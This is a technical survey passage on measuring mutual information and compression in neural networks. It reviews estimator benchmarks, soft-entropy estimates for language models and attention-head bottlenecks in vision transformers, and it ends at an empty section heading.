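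The paper's own method gave 18.4 and 104.2 nats. It estimates the entropy of X with one probability model and the entropy of X given Y with another, then subtracts the second from the first. The difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. On real text, the method gave about 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for sentences and their translations. For shuffled pairs, it gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits, although mutual information can't be negative. Errors of this size are small next to 120 bits, but they are larger than the total information in a one-bit answer.

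### Tests against known answers

Before image data with known mutual information was available, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, tested whether estimates had two properties of mutual information. Estimates should obey the data-processing inequality, and the estimate for two independent pairs of variables taken together should equal the sum of the estimates for each pair. Existing estimators failed both tests. Song and Ermon also proved that, under some conditions, MINE's variance can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, likewise found that lower bounds of this kind have either high bias or high variance when mutual information is large.

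Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Normal*, built 40 tasks whose mutual information is known. They started from distributions for which a formula gives the mutual information, then applied invertible transformations to each variable, which leave that value unchanged. With 10,000 samples, most estimators did well on one-dimensional and normally distributed data. The nearest-neighbour estimator did poorly when only two coordinates of each variable were related and the rest were noise. Its estimate was about 70% of the true value when each variable had 5 dimensions, and 10% when each had 25. The neural estimators were much more accurate. This case may resemble an attention head that writes a name along a few of its 64 dimensions and uses the others for something else.

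The estimates also changed under transformations that did not change the true value. On three-dimensional normal data, the neural estimators were accurate up to about 5 nats. After Czyż and colleagues twisted the same data into a spiral, the estimates became inaccurate at 2 nats. Two heads that carry equal information about the input could therefore get different estimates because they encode it in different shapes.

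Lee and Rhee (2024) tested estimators on images and text in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*. They paired two different images of the same digit, or two different film reviews with the same verdict, so that each pair had only its class in common. With two equally likely classes, each pair shares exactly 1 bit, and joining ten such pairs gives 10 bits. They represented the reviews as 7,680-dimensional embeddings from BERT, a language model. At a true value of 2 bits, MINE's typical error on text was about 0.4 bits. At 10 bits, typical errors were about 0.6 bits for the best version of SMILE, 1.4 for MINE and 4.2 for InfoNCE.

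The number of dimensions had surprisingly little effect on accuracy. For images that shared 1 bit, MINE's estimate stayed at 0.996 or 0.997 bits as Lee and Rhee enlarged the images from 100 to 10,000 pixels. Irrelevant content had a larger effect. When they put the digits on unrelated background pictures, accuracy fell sharply once the background was strong enough, although the true mutual information had not changed.

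They then estimated the information between the two images from the activations of ResNet-50, an image classifier, at different layers. The estimates were accurate in the upper layers and too low in the lower ones, even though the upper layers get all their information from the lower ones. The lower layers held the information in a form that the critics couldn't easily read, and a researcher could have mistaken the low estimates for compression.

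*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) also found that accuracy depends on the form of the data. The tests used photographs paired by class. On 512-dimensional embeddings of the photographs from a trained image network, MINE and InfoNCE were within 0.05 nats of the true value at every level up to 2.3 nats. On the raw pixels, neural estimators failed completely. On a 16-dimensional version of the embeddings, the nearest-neighbour estimator was within 0.01 nats, while an estimator based on diffusion models was off by about 4 nats when the true value was zero. No estimator was the most accurate in every test, and all of them levelled off when the true value was high enough.

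Part of the difficulty at high values is numerical. For two jointly normal variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information I is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). At 2 nats, the correlation is about 0.991. Underestimating that correlation by 0.01 lowers the estimate of I by about 0.37 nats, and the sensitivity to very small errors grows roughly as e^(2I).

### A protocol with error bars and warnings

These benchmarks help to choose an estimator, but someone with real activations can't compare the result with the truth. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, designed a procedure that is supposed to reveal when its own estimate is unreliable:

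1. Train a critic on most of the data and evaluate it on the rest after each epoch. Stop where the held-out estimate peaks, and record the training estimate from that epoch.
2. The critic first reduces each variable to a few numbers. Increase how many it may use until the estimate stops rising.
3. Split the data into 2 equal parts, then 3, and so on up to 10, and repeat the estimate on every part. This shows how the estimate changes as the sample shrinks.
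4. Plot the estimates against the number of parts. If the points lie close to a straight line, extend it to zero parts, which stands for unlimited data, and report that value with an error margin. If the relation is too curved, report failure.

The first step records the training estimate, which goes against normal practice. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the held-out estimate is too low on average, and that the training estimate is close to the truth when the critic is nearly optimal. The result is therefore a point estimate with an error margin, not a guaranteed bound.

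Their main test used 10 pairs of related hidden variables that shared 4 bits in total. Random neural networks turned each set of 10 into 500 dimensions. They compared several methods on these data:

| Method | 256 samples, bits | 16,384 samples, bits |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol, with InfoNCE | 4.1 ± 0.2 | 3.7 ± 0.1 |
| f-DIME, another neural estimator | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Compressing each variable separately first | 0.65 | 1.6 |
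| MINDE, based on diffusion models | failed | 131 or 412, depending on the version |
| True value | 4 | 4 |

The nearest-neighbour estimator gave between 1 and 2.8 bits. The protocol gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits on noisy handwritten digits paired by class (784 dimensions, 16,384 samples), where the true value is about 3.3 bits.

The good results depend on having few hidden variables. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 hidden variables, the estimate recovered only part of the information even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 hidden variables, it remained far too low. Their theory, which assumes normally distributed hidden variables, suggests that the number of samples needed to detect any information grows roughly as the square of the number of hidden variables, divided by the information they share. For the same amount of information, ten times as many hidden variables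 would need about a hundred times as many samples.

The protocol's warnings are less dependable than its estimates. Abdelaleem and colleagues ran it with the same small critic on the 40 tasks from Czyż and colleagues, and it flagged six results as unreliable. All six were within 0.04 nats of the truth. Of the 34 results without a flag, six were too low by more than twice their stated margin. The worst were on two spiral tasks, where the protocol estimated 0.69 ± 0.04 and 0.64 ± 0.04 nats and the true value was 1.02. A researcher who didn't know the true value would have had little reason to distrust these estimates. A wider critic corrected them to 0.99 and 1.04, but the protocol flagged the second corrected result as unreliable.

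Abdelaleem and colleagues note that their estimates were never significantly too high, and they consider modest underestimates a minor concern. This is reasonable for a scientist who wants to avoid reporting a relationship that doesn't exist. But for someone looking for compression, an underestimate of I(X;T) is a false positive, because it makes T look more compressed than it is.

### Whether attention heads meet the assumption

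None of these tests used the output of an attention head. A head has 64 or 128 dimensions, compared with 500 in the main test, but the assumption concerns how many independent ways the two variables vary together. A one-bit answer and the head's output can share only a single yes-or-no distinction, so the assumption is easy to satisfy if the head writes the answer in a readable form.

The assumption is more doubtful for the input. A head's output depends entirely on the prompt, so everything that varies in the output is shared with the input. There could be as many hidden variables as there are directions in which the output varies by more than the added noise. A name mover's output might vary in only a few directions on prompts that differ mainly in their names, and in many more on ordinary text. The second step of the protocol can check this, because the width at which the estimate stops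 rising indicates how many hidden variables the data contain.

Even with few hidden variables, mutual information can be too high to estimate reliably if each variable carries a lot of information. By the formula for Gaussian noise, a direction whose variance is 100 times that of the noise carries 3.33 bits. Ten such independent directions carry 33 bits, which is roughly the most that could ever be guaranteed from 10,000 samples. Sixty-four carry 213 bits, or 32 bits if signal and noise have equal variance. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested their protocol only up to about 10 bits.

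These tests don't use the fact that a researcher who chooses the noise knows the exact probability of each response to a given input. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, estimated how much thousands of recorded brain cells reveal about which of 32 stimuli an animal encountered, which is at most 5 bits. They modelled the probability of each response to each stimulus, drew simulated responses from the model, and averaged log₂ [P(response|stimulus) / P(response)]. The estimates closely matched the exact answer in simulations that had one. They found that the hard part is knowing the response probabilities, for which they had to assume that cells respond independently once the stimulus is fixed. A head with added Gaussian noise doesn't require that assumption.

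The same averaging would therefore work for a head on a fixed set of prompts. It would remove much of the estimation error, but the result would still depend on the noise level. Heads that separate all the prompts despite the noise would all score close to the maximum, which is the logarithm of the number of prompts.

### Target information is easier to measure than input information

If the answer is one of two equally likely names, I(T;Y) must lie between 0 and 1 bit. If a classifier gets 90% of 1,000 new prompts right, its true accuracy is probably at least 88%. By Fano's inequality, I(T;Y) is then probably between about 0.47 and 1 bit. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a more general interval for discrete variables, which needs only the number of values and samples. This interval is wider, extending about 0.4 bits either way for two binary variables and 10,000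 samples.

Target information is still hard to rule out, because a classifier may do no better than chance even when the head writes the name, if the name is in a form that the classifier can't use. But a high I(T;Y) is easy to establish, and the argument about useful heads requires a high value.

For input information, the argument instead requires a low value of I(X;T), which lower bounds can't establish, and the possible values may range up to hundreds of bits. Ceilings, weak critics and small samples also mostly pull the estimate down, so the estimators' usual errors can look like compression.

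These errors carry over to the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), which is meant to be higher for heads that keep little except the answer. If two heads each carry 1 bit about the answer, but one carries 20 bits about the input and the other 200, their true ratios are 0.05 and 0.005. If InfoNCE with batches of 128 gives its maximum of 7 bits for both, each ratio becomes 0.14. Among heads above that maximum, ranking by this ratio would be the same as ranking by target information alone, so the compression estimate would add nothing to what an ordinary classifier can measure.

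### Substitutes that are easier to estimate

Some researchers replace mutual information with sliced mutual information, a related quantity that Goldfeld and Greenewald proposed in 2021. It projects each variable onto a random line, measures the information between the two resulting numbers, and averages over many lines. This avoids the problem of many dimensions, because nearest-neighbour estimators work well on pairs of single numbers. However, it does not satisfy the data-processing inequality, since processing a variable can make its information easier to detect along a random line and so raise the score. Abdelaleem and colleagues obtained 1.13 bits with it on their 4-bit task and warn against reading it as an estimate of mutual information. Sliced mutual information could also miss what a head specialises in. In 64 dimensions, a random line typically picks up only about an eighth of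 a signal that lies along one direction, mixed with everything in the other 63.

V-information, from *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* by Xu, Zhao and colleagues, measures how much information about Y a restricted set of predictors can extract from T. The researcher chooses the set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The V-information from T to Y is the lowest average prediction loss V can achieve without seeing T, minus the lowest with T. If Y is one of two equally likely names, the loss without T is 1 bit. If the best linear classifier using T lowers the loss to 0.3 bits, T has 0.7 bits of V-information about the name.

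V-information meets Amjad and Geiger's objection that mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. A suitable V could even approximate what later components can read, although it wouldn't show that they do read it. However, V-information depends on the choice of V, is generally asymmetric between T and Y, and can increase when a later layer turns the same content into a simpler form. It is better suited to measuring information about the answer than about the input. When a linear reader can't reconstruct the prompt from a head's output, the head may have discarded the prompt or encoded it in a way that a linear reader can't decode.

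## A soft-entropy estimate for whole language models

Most neural estimators train a new critic for every pair of variables, which takes a lot of compute for a model with dozens of layers and many training checkpoints. Conklin and colleagues used soft entropy, which takes less compute, to estimate input and target information in dozens of language models. Soft entropy only compares each activation with a fixed set of random directions. Conklin (2025) introduced it in *Information Structure in Mappings* because binning takes too much memory at this scale. With 50 bins per dimension, the activations need about 50 times as much memory.

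### From activations to an estimate

Here an activation is the vector in the residual stream at one token position, after one layer. The estimate for a layer takes six steps:

1. Divide each activation by its length, so that only its direction remains. All activations then lie on a sphere of radius 1.
2. Draw 100 random directions from the same sphere and keep them fixed.
3. Compute the cosine between the activation and each of the 100 directions. Divide the cosines by a small number, the temperature, and apply a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Directions closer to the activation get larger weights.
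4. Average the weights over all positions in all the texts, and take the entropy of the result.
5. Average the weights again over only those positions that share a label, such as the token "bank", and take the entropy of that result. Do this for every label, then average these entropies in proportion to how often each label occurs.
6. Subtract the entropy in step 5 from the entropy in step 4.

A small example has four directions and two equally likely tokens. Activations always get the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) for one token and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) for the other. The average is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), which has an entropy of 1.722 bits. Each token's weights have an entropy of 1.357 bits, so the estimate is the difference, 0.365 bits. But the two tokens never produce the same activation, so the activation identifies the token and the true mutual information is 1 bit.

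The soft assignment accounts for the missing 0.635 bits. If we pick one direction at random, using the weights as probabilities, the estimate equals the information that the pick carries about the label. The pick depends on the label only through the activation, so by the data-processing inequality it can't carry more information about the label than the activation does. With 100 directions, it also can't carry more than log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Apart from sampling error, soft entropy is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and a low value doesn't show that an activation contains little information about the label.

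The shortfall is larger when the two activations point in more similar directions. If their weights were (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1), the estimate would be 0.036 bits, although the tokens would still be perfectly distinguishable. The method thus measures how much the activations for different labels differ in direction, which is closer to the geometric compression that Adilova and colleagues studied than to I(X;T).

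Rare labels cause an error in the opposite direction. A label that occurs only once has a single activation to average, so its entropy comes out too low and the estimate too high.

### Setting the temperature

The temperature sets how sensitive the weights are to differences in direction. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, which is 0.125 in 64 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. If the temperature were the same for every model, the cosines in the larger space would be nearly equal after being divided by it. The weights would then be almost uniform, and larger models would seem to spread their activations more evenly.

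Conklin and colleagues correct for this by considering the most concentrated case, in which all activations point the same way and the softmax blurs that point into a small patch on the sphere. They choose the temperature at which this patch differs from a uniform distribution by log m, where m is the number of directions. That is also the largest difference that m weights can express. The solution is approximately

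ε ≈ 1/√(2d ln m)

For 100 directions, this gives a temperature of about 0.005 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.04 in 64. At both temperatures, a direction whose cosine is higher than another's by the typical amount gets about 21 times the weight. Using the 64-dimensional temperature in 4,096 dimensions would reduce that ratio to about 1.5.

The calibration makes the scale comparable between models of different widths. It doesn't ensure that the temperature matches the differences that later layers respond to, so it is still a choice of noise level, though one determined by d and m rather than by the researcher's judgement.

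### Evidence that the estimator works

Conklin and colleagues write that the estimator converges to the true entropy of a distribution. The supporting evidence is a benchmark in Conklin's thesis on samples from random normal distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions. Soft entropy was more accurate than binning and slightly less accurate than clustering in the higher dimensions. It also needed fewer samples than either.

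This benchmark is a limited check because it tested entropy rather than mutual information and required a conversion to differential entropy, the version for continuous variables. The differential entropy of a normal distribution depends on its scale, which the first step of the method removes, so the conversion has to supply the part that depends on scale. Conklin acknowledges that the conversion may add error and that mixtures of normal distributions would be more like real activations. The thesis also used an earlier version of the method, with the same temperature for every width and usually 50 directions.

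Conklin and colleagues make a more modest claim in the later work. They say they estimate a quantity useful for comparing models on the same data, not the entropy of a model's true distribution.

### Two phases in some models

Ideally, X would be all the text up to the current position and Y everything after it. Because almost every long passage occurs only once, Conklin and colleagues label each position with short runs of tokens instead. X is the current token, alone or with up to three tokens before it, and Y is the same number of tokens after it. They average the estimates over all layers and divide by log 100, so the maximum is 1.

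They applied this estimate to checkpoints of the open model OLMo2 7B, using 10,000 passages of web text. With single tokens as labels, information about both the current and the next token rose early in training. Roughly when the model's prediction error began to level off, information about the current token started to fall slowly, while information about the next token stayed about the same. With three or four tokens as labels, both fell in this later phase.

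The 32-billion-parameter version followed the same course, but the 1-billion-parameter version did not. After the initial rise, its estimates moved back and forth and the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T) drifted down. Bhatia (2026), in *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting*, attributes this to its 4 trillion tokens of training data, far more than a model of its size can meaningfully hold.

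Results from other models cast doubt on the idea that compression requires about 7 billion parameters. Pythia 1.4B, trained on about 300 billion tokens, showed both phases, while Pythia 6.9B was still expanding late in training on the same data. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model is undertrained and that the 1B OLMo2 model was trained on too much data for its size. Both explanations are plausible, but together they could explain almost any result. A better test would be to predict which models will compress, then train models of several sizes on several amounts of data.

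The two-phase pattern in OLMo2 7B also appeared with 50 directions instead of 100, on instruction data and exam questions as well as web text, and when every label counted equally instead of in proportion to its frequency. It is therefore unlikely that one set of directions or one dataset produced the pattern. But these checks all use soft entropy, so they can't establish whether activations lost information or moved closer together in direction.

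Longer labels also brought the ratio closer to 1, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to pressure on the model to represent tokens in context. Rare labels could explain part of the change. If every run of preceding tokens and every run of following tokens occurred only once, each label would identify a single position. The estimates of I(X;T) and I(T;Y) would then be identical, and the ratio would be 1 even for an untrained model. Conklin and colleagues found that estimates for up to three tokens began to settle by 5,000 passages, but they describe the four-token estimates as noisy.

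### Correlations with benchmark scores

To find out whether compression matters for performance, Conklin and colleagues estimated it for 47 open models from six families, using web text and single tokens as labels. They then correlated these estimates with the models' average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following. They also measured "preference information", which is how well a model's activations separate answers raters preferred from those they rejected.

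| Measure | Rank correlation with average score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Input information, I(X;T) | −0.38 | 0.006 |
| Target information, I(T;Y) | 0.08 | 0.575 |
| Ratio, I(T;Y)/I(X;T) | 0.52 | < 0.001 |
| Preference information | 0.76 | < 0.001 |

Models with a higher ratio tended to score better, although they had not necessarily retained more about the next token. With only 47 models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.52 would run from roughly 0.26 to 0.71 even if the models were independent, and the interval for the correlation of −0.38 would run from about −0.61 to −0.09. The real uncertainty is larger because models in the same family share data and training methods. It is therefore unclear how much the ratio adds to input information alone.

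Model size is an obvious alternative explanation, since larger models usually score better and the larger OLMo2 models compressed more. Above their plots, Conklin and colleagues print partial correlations that control for parameter count, but they rely on the uncontrolled correlations in their discussion. Even the partial correlations don't account for the amount and quality of training data, which could affect both compression and scores.

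Conklin's thesis controls for these factors better by comparing 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting point. It measured the entropy of each copy's activations after pretraining and correlated the results with accuracy after fine-tuning. Overall entropy did not significantly predict accuracy on judging sentiment (−0.15) or relating two sentences (0.04). The kind of information mattered more. Copies with a larger share of their entropy devoted to context did better at relating sentences (0.41), and copies with a larger share devoted to single tokens did slightly better at sentiment (0.25).

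These correlations treat five further-trained versions of each copy as separate cases, which makes them look more certain than they are. The thesis also did not test the ratio. Still, the information a representation retained predicted performance better than its overall compression did. The strong result for preference information fits this, although Conklin and colleagues note that the preferred answers in their data were often also more correct.

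Hosking argues, in a podcast conversation that Bhatia describes, that behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal how a model represents information. Yet the main outside evidence that the compression measure reflects anything useful is benchmark scores, which measure behaviour. Conklin and colleagues didn't replace activations or change training runs. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* comes closer to a causal test, with a training algorithm for GPT-2 that switches between memorising and reducing the entropy of the model's representations. But it uses a different measure, matrix-based entropy, and because it intervenes on training as a whole, it can't establish what a particular component does.

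### "Optimal" and "forgetting"

Conklin and colleagues call a model optimally compressed when its ratio is near 1, which places it near the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T). Finding the true information-bottleneck curve for language required too much computation for vocabularies above 50,000 tokens. They acknowledge in a footnote that the line is generally a looser bound than the true curve. Because the next token is rarely certain, even the best possible representation would usually fall below the line, so a model's distance from the line doesn't measure its distance from the optimum.

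With short labels, the line isn't a strict limit either. The line follows from the data-processing inequality, which requires that the activation depend on Y only through X. If X is just the current token, a transformer breaks this condition because its activations also depend on earlier tokens. In prompts that all end in "gave a drink to", the current token is always "to", so the activation at the last position has no information about X, but it may still have a full bit of information about whether "Mary" or "John" comes next.

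A language model's soft-entropy estimate can fall without the model forgetting its prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, different prompts never produce the same hidden state. GPT-2 meets all of these conditions, according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of how to compute the prompt from the final layer's activations. In such a model the exact I(X;T), with the whole prompt as X, stays at its maximum, as in the small deterministic networks. A fall in the soft-entropy estimate means that activations with different labels have become harder to tell apart by direction at the chosen temperature, so a coarse measurement of the activations would lose information even though their exact values still determine the prompt.

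### Whole models and single heads

Conklin and colleagues average over layers partly because they doubt that parts are the right unit of analysis. In a companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin argues that large distributed systems are hard to understand from their parts alone, yet that most interpretability research studies individual heads, layers or subspaces.

A result in the thesis supports this concern. Conklin measured the entropy of Pythia models of increasing size, using both whole layers and blocks of 32 dimensions. The entropy of whole layers rose with model size, but the entropy of the blocks fell again in the largest models, until the 12-billion-parameter model almost matched the smallest. Conklin compares this to Morse code, which has a smaller alphabet than English but needs longer messages. Each part of a large model may hold less because the information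 is spread across more parts. A head with low input information might therefore be one of many that each carry a small piece of the answer, rather than the one that supplies it.

The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit support the same argument, since the effect of removing one head depends on what the others do. But averaging over layers doesn't solve this problem, because Conklin and colleagues estimate each layer separately and never measure the information two layers carry jointly. Their average therefore misses synergy between layers, just as a head-by-head measure misses synergy between heads. An average over a whole model also can't identify which components perform a task. The argument is a good reason to measure groups of heads as well as single ones, but a single head's compression could still be informative.

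Nobody in this line of work has yet applied the method to a single attention head. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used it on a transformer that plans routes, but again averaged over layers. The thesis describes a "multi-headed" version, but its heads are blocks of consecutive dimensions rather than attention heads.

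The calculation itself would be easy for a head with 64 dimensions, once the researcher had recalibrated the temperature. The harder decisions concern what to measure:

- **The labels.** The current token is useless when all prompts end in the same word. The researcher could label each prompt by the right name, the place or the full text. With the full text, every label occurs once, so the estimate simply measures how widely the head's outputs spread over different directions.
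- **The length of the output.** A head might write a long vector for one name and a short one in the same direction for the other. Soft entropy would give 0 bits, although the true value is 1 bit. Discarding length does have an advantage, because it makes the estimate immune to the arbitrary rescaling that affects methods with a fixed amount of noise. Conklin and colleagues also cite evidence that length mostly encodes word frequency, but that evidence concerns whole embeddings rather than the outputs of heads.
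- **The average output.** Suppose a head always writes the same large vector, plus a component a tenth as long that points one way for Mary and the opposite way for John. With 100 directions, the estimate would typically be below 0.1 bits. If the researcher subtracted the head's average output first, it would be close to 1 bit.

Even a sensible set of choices can distort comparisons between heads. Suppose that, for the imaginary head that writes both the name and the place, each of the four prompts gives a weight of 0.7 to its own direction and 0.1 to each of the other three. The estimates are then 0.64 bits about the prompt and 0.28 bits about the name. For a head that writes only the name, with the weights from the earlier example, both estimates are 0.365 bits. The ratio of name information to prompt information is 0.43 for the first head and 1 for the second, which correctly ranks the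 name-only head higher. But that head also appears to carry more information about the name, although both heads carry 1 bit. Before concluding that two real heads retain different amounts of information, a researcher would need to test the method on 64-dimensional data with known mutual information and repeat it with several sets of random directions.

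## A vision transformer trained with a bottleneck on every attention head

Goldfeld and colleagues built noise into small networks, which made I(X;T) finite and allowed it to change. The same can be done with attention heads. If each head's output passes through a noisy channel before it reaches the residual stream, the amount of information that gets through is a real property of the model.

### Adding noise to a trained network

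The simplest version leaves the weights of a trained network unchanged. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, developed it for attribution, which means scoring the parts of an input by how much they contribute to a prediction. They replaced an intermediate activation R of an image classifier with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as R, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each activation gets through. For each image, they started with λ close to 1 and adjusted it over ten steps to minimise the classification error plus β times an upper bound on the information that Z carries about R. The result is a map of how many bits each region of the image contributes.

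If a region gets zero bits, the network can classify the image without it. But Schulz and colleagues add that the network might still use the region when there is no noise. A low score therefore means that the information was dispensable, not that the activation carried little information. The difference is largest when evidence is redundant. If a picture shows several objects of the same class, the method may discard some of them, and a head with backups could get a low score for the same reason.

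The noise also changes the network's answers. The image classifier ResNet-50 was right on 76.0% of images without noise and 98.4% with the fitted noise. Accuracy rose because the fitting uses the correct label and suppresses evidence for other classes. With a penalty ten times as strong, accuracy was 42.7%.

In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to BERT. They fitted the noise after the ninth layer, deleted the 11% of tokens with the highest scores, and ran BERT on the remaining text without noise. On film reviews, this lowered the probability of the target class by 0.229, compared with 0.090 when the tokens were chosen by integrated gradients and 0.038 when they were chosen by LIME, two established attribution methods. On news articles, the noise method did slightly worse than both.

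The scores also depend on where the noise is added. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, found that different layers highlighted different parts of the same image, and that no single layer gave the best map for most images. They got better maps by using the same λ in several layers at once. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval*, use a variant alongside separate ablations to study search-ranking models. They value that the variant acts on all components at once, but warn that fitting the noise can be unstable.

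Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, objects that these methods perturb a network in ways it never encountered in training, so the results may not be faithful to how it normally works. The deletion test by Jiang and colleagues partly answers this objection, because scores obtained with noise predicted behaviour without noise, but the test covered tokens, not components. The objection also applies to most ablations, which give later components inputs they rarely or never received in training.

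### Training with the noise in place

Murphy instead trains the model with the noise from the start. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them the way a language model processes tokens. Murphy used ViT-Tiny, which has 36 heads, three in each of its 12 layers. Each head produces a 64-dimensional vector for every patch, and with the standard settings an image has 196 patches. Patches exchange information only through attention, so a bottleneck on every head controls all communication between them.

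Each bottleneck works in four steps:

1. The head computes its vector for a patch as usual.
2. An encoder network converts this vector into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of a latent variable z.
3. The model draws z at random from the normal distributions with those means and standard deviations.
4. A decoder network converts z back into a vector of the original size. The usual output matrix then projects this vector into the residual stream.

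Training minimises

classification loss + β × (sum over heads and patches of KL(N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1)))

The KL divergence here compares the distribution of z for one patch with a standard normal. β multiplies the information term, so a large β means strong compression, as in the work of Alemi and colleagues.

The encoder can set a different noise level for every message, whereas Goldfeld and colleagues fixed the noise in advance. This removes the problem of arbitrary rescaling, because if a head's vector became ten times larger, an encoder could still produce the same μ and σ, and the KL divergence would not change. The model also can't avoid the penalty by making its messages much larger than the noise, because the KL divergence grows with μ².

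In a thesis, Fehr (2025) trains stacked attention layers with a different variational bottleneck and also uses the bottleneck to reinterpret transformers trained without one.

### Why the penalty is an upper bound

For one latent dimension, the divergence in nats is

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If μ = 0 and σ = 1, the divergence is zero and z is pure noise. If μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, it is ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 2.32 nats, or 3.34 bits. When z has several dimensions, the total divergence is the sum over them.

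The information that z carries about the head's vector Δ is also an average KL divergence, but it compares each patch's distribution with q(z), the average distribution over all patches. The penalty compares it with the standard normal distribution instead. The two are related by

average penalty = I(Δ;z) + KL(q(z) ‖ N(0, 1))

The last term can't be negative, so the average penalty is at least the information z carries about Δ. Because z depends on the image only through Δ, it can't carry more information about the image than about Δ, by the data-processing inequality. The average penalty is therefore also an upper bound on the information z carries about the image.

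The bound can be loose or exact. In these imaginary cases, σ is always 0.5:

| Values of μ | Average penalty, nats | Information transmitted, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 for every patch | 2.32 | 0 |
| 2 for half the patches, −2 for the others | 2.32 | 0.69 |
| Normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When z is the same for every patch apart from noise, it transmits nothing. Training discourages this waste, since the encoder could set μ to 0 and σ to 1 and the decoder could supply the constant vector. When the average distribution of z is exactly standard normal, the bound equals the true value.

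A claim of compression needs this kind of bound, and it is easy to compute because the encoder gives μ and σ for every patch. Nobody has to train a critic or estimate a distribution from samples. Murphy can also estimate the mutual information between a message and the patch that received it, using the same averaging method as Li, Tian and colleagues.

The sum of the penalties is an upper bound on how much information all the heads transmit together. If two heads transmit the same information, the sum counts it twice, so training also discourages redundancy.

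### How much information attention needs

Murphy trained a separate model for each value of β on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. For comparison, a model with its attention blocks removed classified 69.2% of new images correctly, and an unmodified ViT-Tiny 78.2%, so attention added 9 percentage points on this task. The model without attention did so well because it averages over patches before it classifies the image, so each patch in effect contributes a prediction based on its own contents. An image's patches often predicted more than 50 different classes. As the heads transmitted more information, the predictions became more alike.

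Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points when the heads transmitted about one nat for every ten patches, and by roughly another 2 points at about one nat per patch. Over much of the range, accuracy increased roughly linearly with the logarithm of the information transmitted. More than half of the benefit of attention required more than one nat per patch.

For an image with 196 patches, these two levels come to about 28 and 283 bits, both much more than the 6.6 bits needed to identify one of 100 classes. The totals can't be compared directly with the entropy of the answer, because they count information separately for every patch that receives it. If the heads sent the same one-bit fact about the image to all 196 patches, the total would be at least 196 bits. The high totals therefore don't show that most of the information was irrelevant to the answer. Murphy does not report the target information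 of individual heads.

At β = 0, training does not penalize information, but accuracy was still up to about 1 point below that of the unmodified model. Even this model, the least compressed in the series, differs from an ordinary vision transformer because it still has the encoder, the random draw and the decoder. Murphy suggests that these have a small effect of their own.

### What the first active heads do

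Murphy calls a head active if its KL divergence exceeds 0.01 nats for at least one patch in the validation set. One head was active at β = 10, four at β = 4, fourteen at β = 1 and all 36 at β = 0.01. The active head at β = 10 transmitted little, with a divergence below 0.5 nats for 99% of patches.

That head is in the last layer, and its message used only one latent dimension, so each patch's message is effectively a single positive or negative number. Patches with strongly negative values often belonged to repeated patterns, which suggested that the head marks repetition. To test this, Murphy pasted copies of a randomly chosen patch elsewhere in the same image, for 1,024 images. The original patch's message shifted further as the number of copies rose from 4 to 16 to 64. One of the active heads at β = 4 responded the same way, while another showed no systematic change. Models trained from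 two other random starting points at β = 10 also had an active head that seemed to respond to repetition, and its messages closely matched those of the original head.

Murphy did not ablate any heads (disable one in a trained model and measure the change in accuracy). Editing the input images by pasting copies of a patch tests what causes the head to send a message, but not how the message affects the classification. At β = 10, only one head is active, so comparing that model with the one without attention comes close to an ablation. But Murphy trained the two models separately, so their other weights also differ.

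The training method provides indirect evidence that active heads matter. Each nat of a head's KL divergence adds β to the training objective, so a message that didn't reduce the classification loss would tend to disappear. However, ablating a head with a low KL divergence could change more answers than ablating one with a high KL divergence.

These models would be well suited to an ablation experiment that replaces one head's z with random draws from the standard normal distribution, records the loss of accuracy, and repeats this for each of the other heads. At high β, most patches already receive something close to such draws, so this ablation would perturb the model less than setting a head's output to zero usually does. The experiment would show whether heads that transmit more information also have larger effects on accuracy.

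In this setting, low input information on its own is a sign that a head does nothing, like the hypothetical head that always writes the same vector. At β = 10, ranking heads from most to least compressed would put the 35 inactive heads first and the only useful head last.

*Transformers as Communication Systems* extends the same design to self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from images without labels. It also examines how the transmitted information is distributed across layers, heads and patches.

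### From compressed models to ordinary ones

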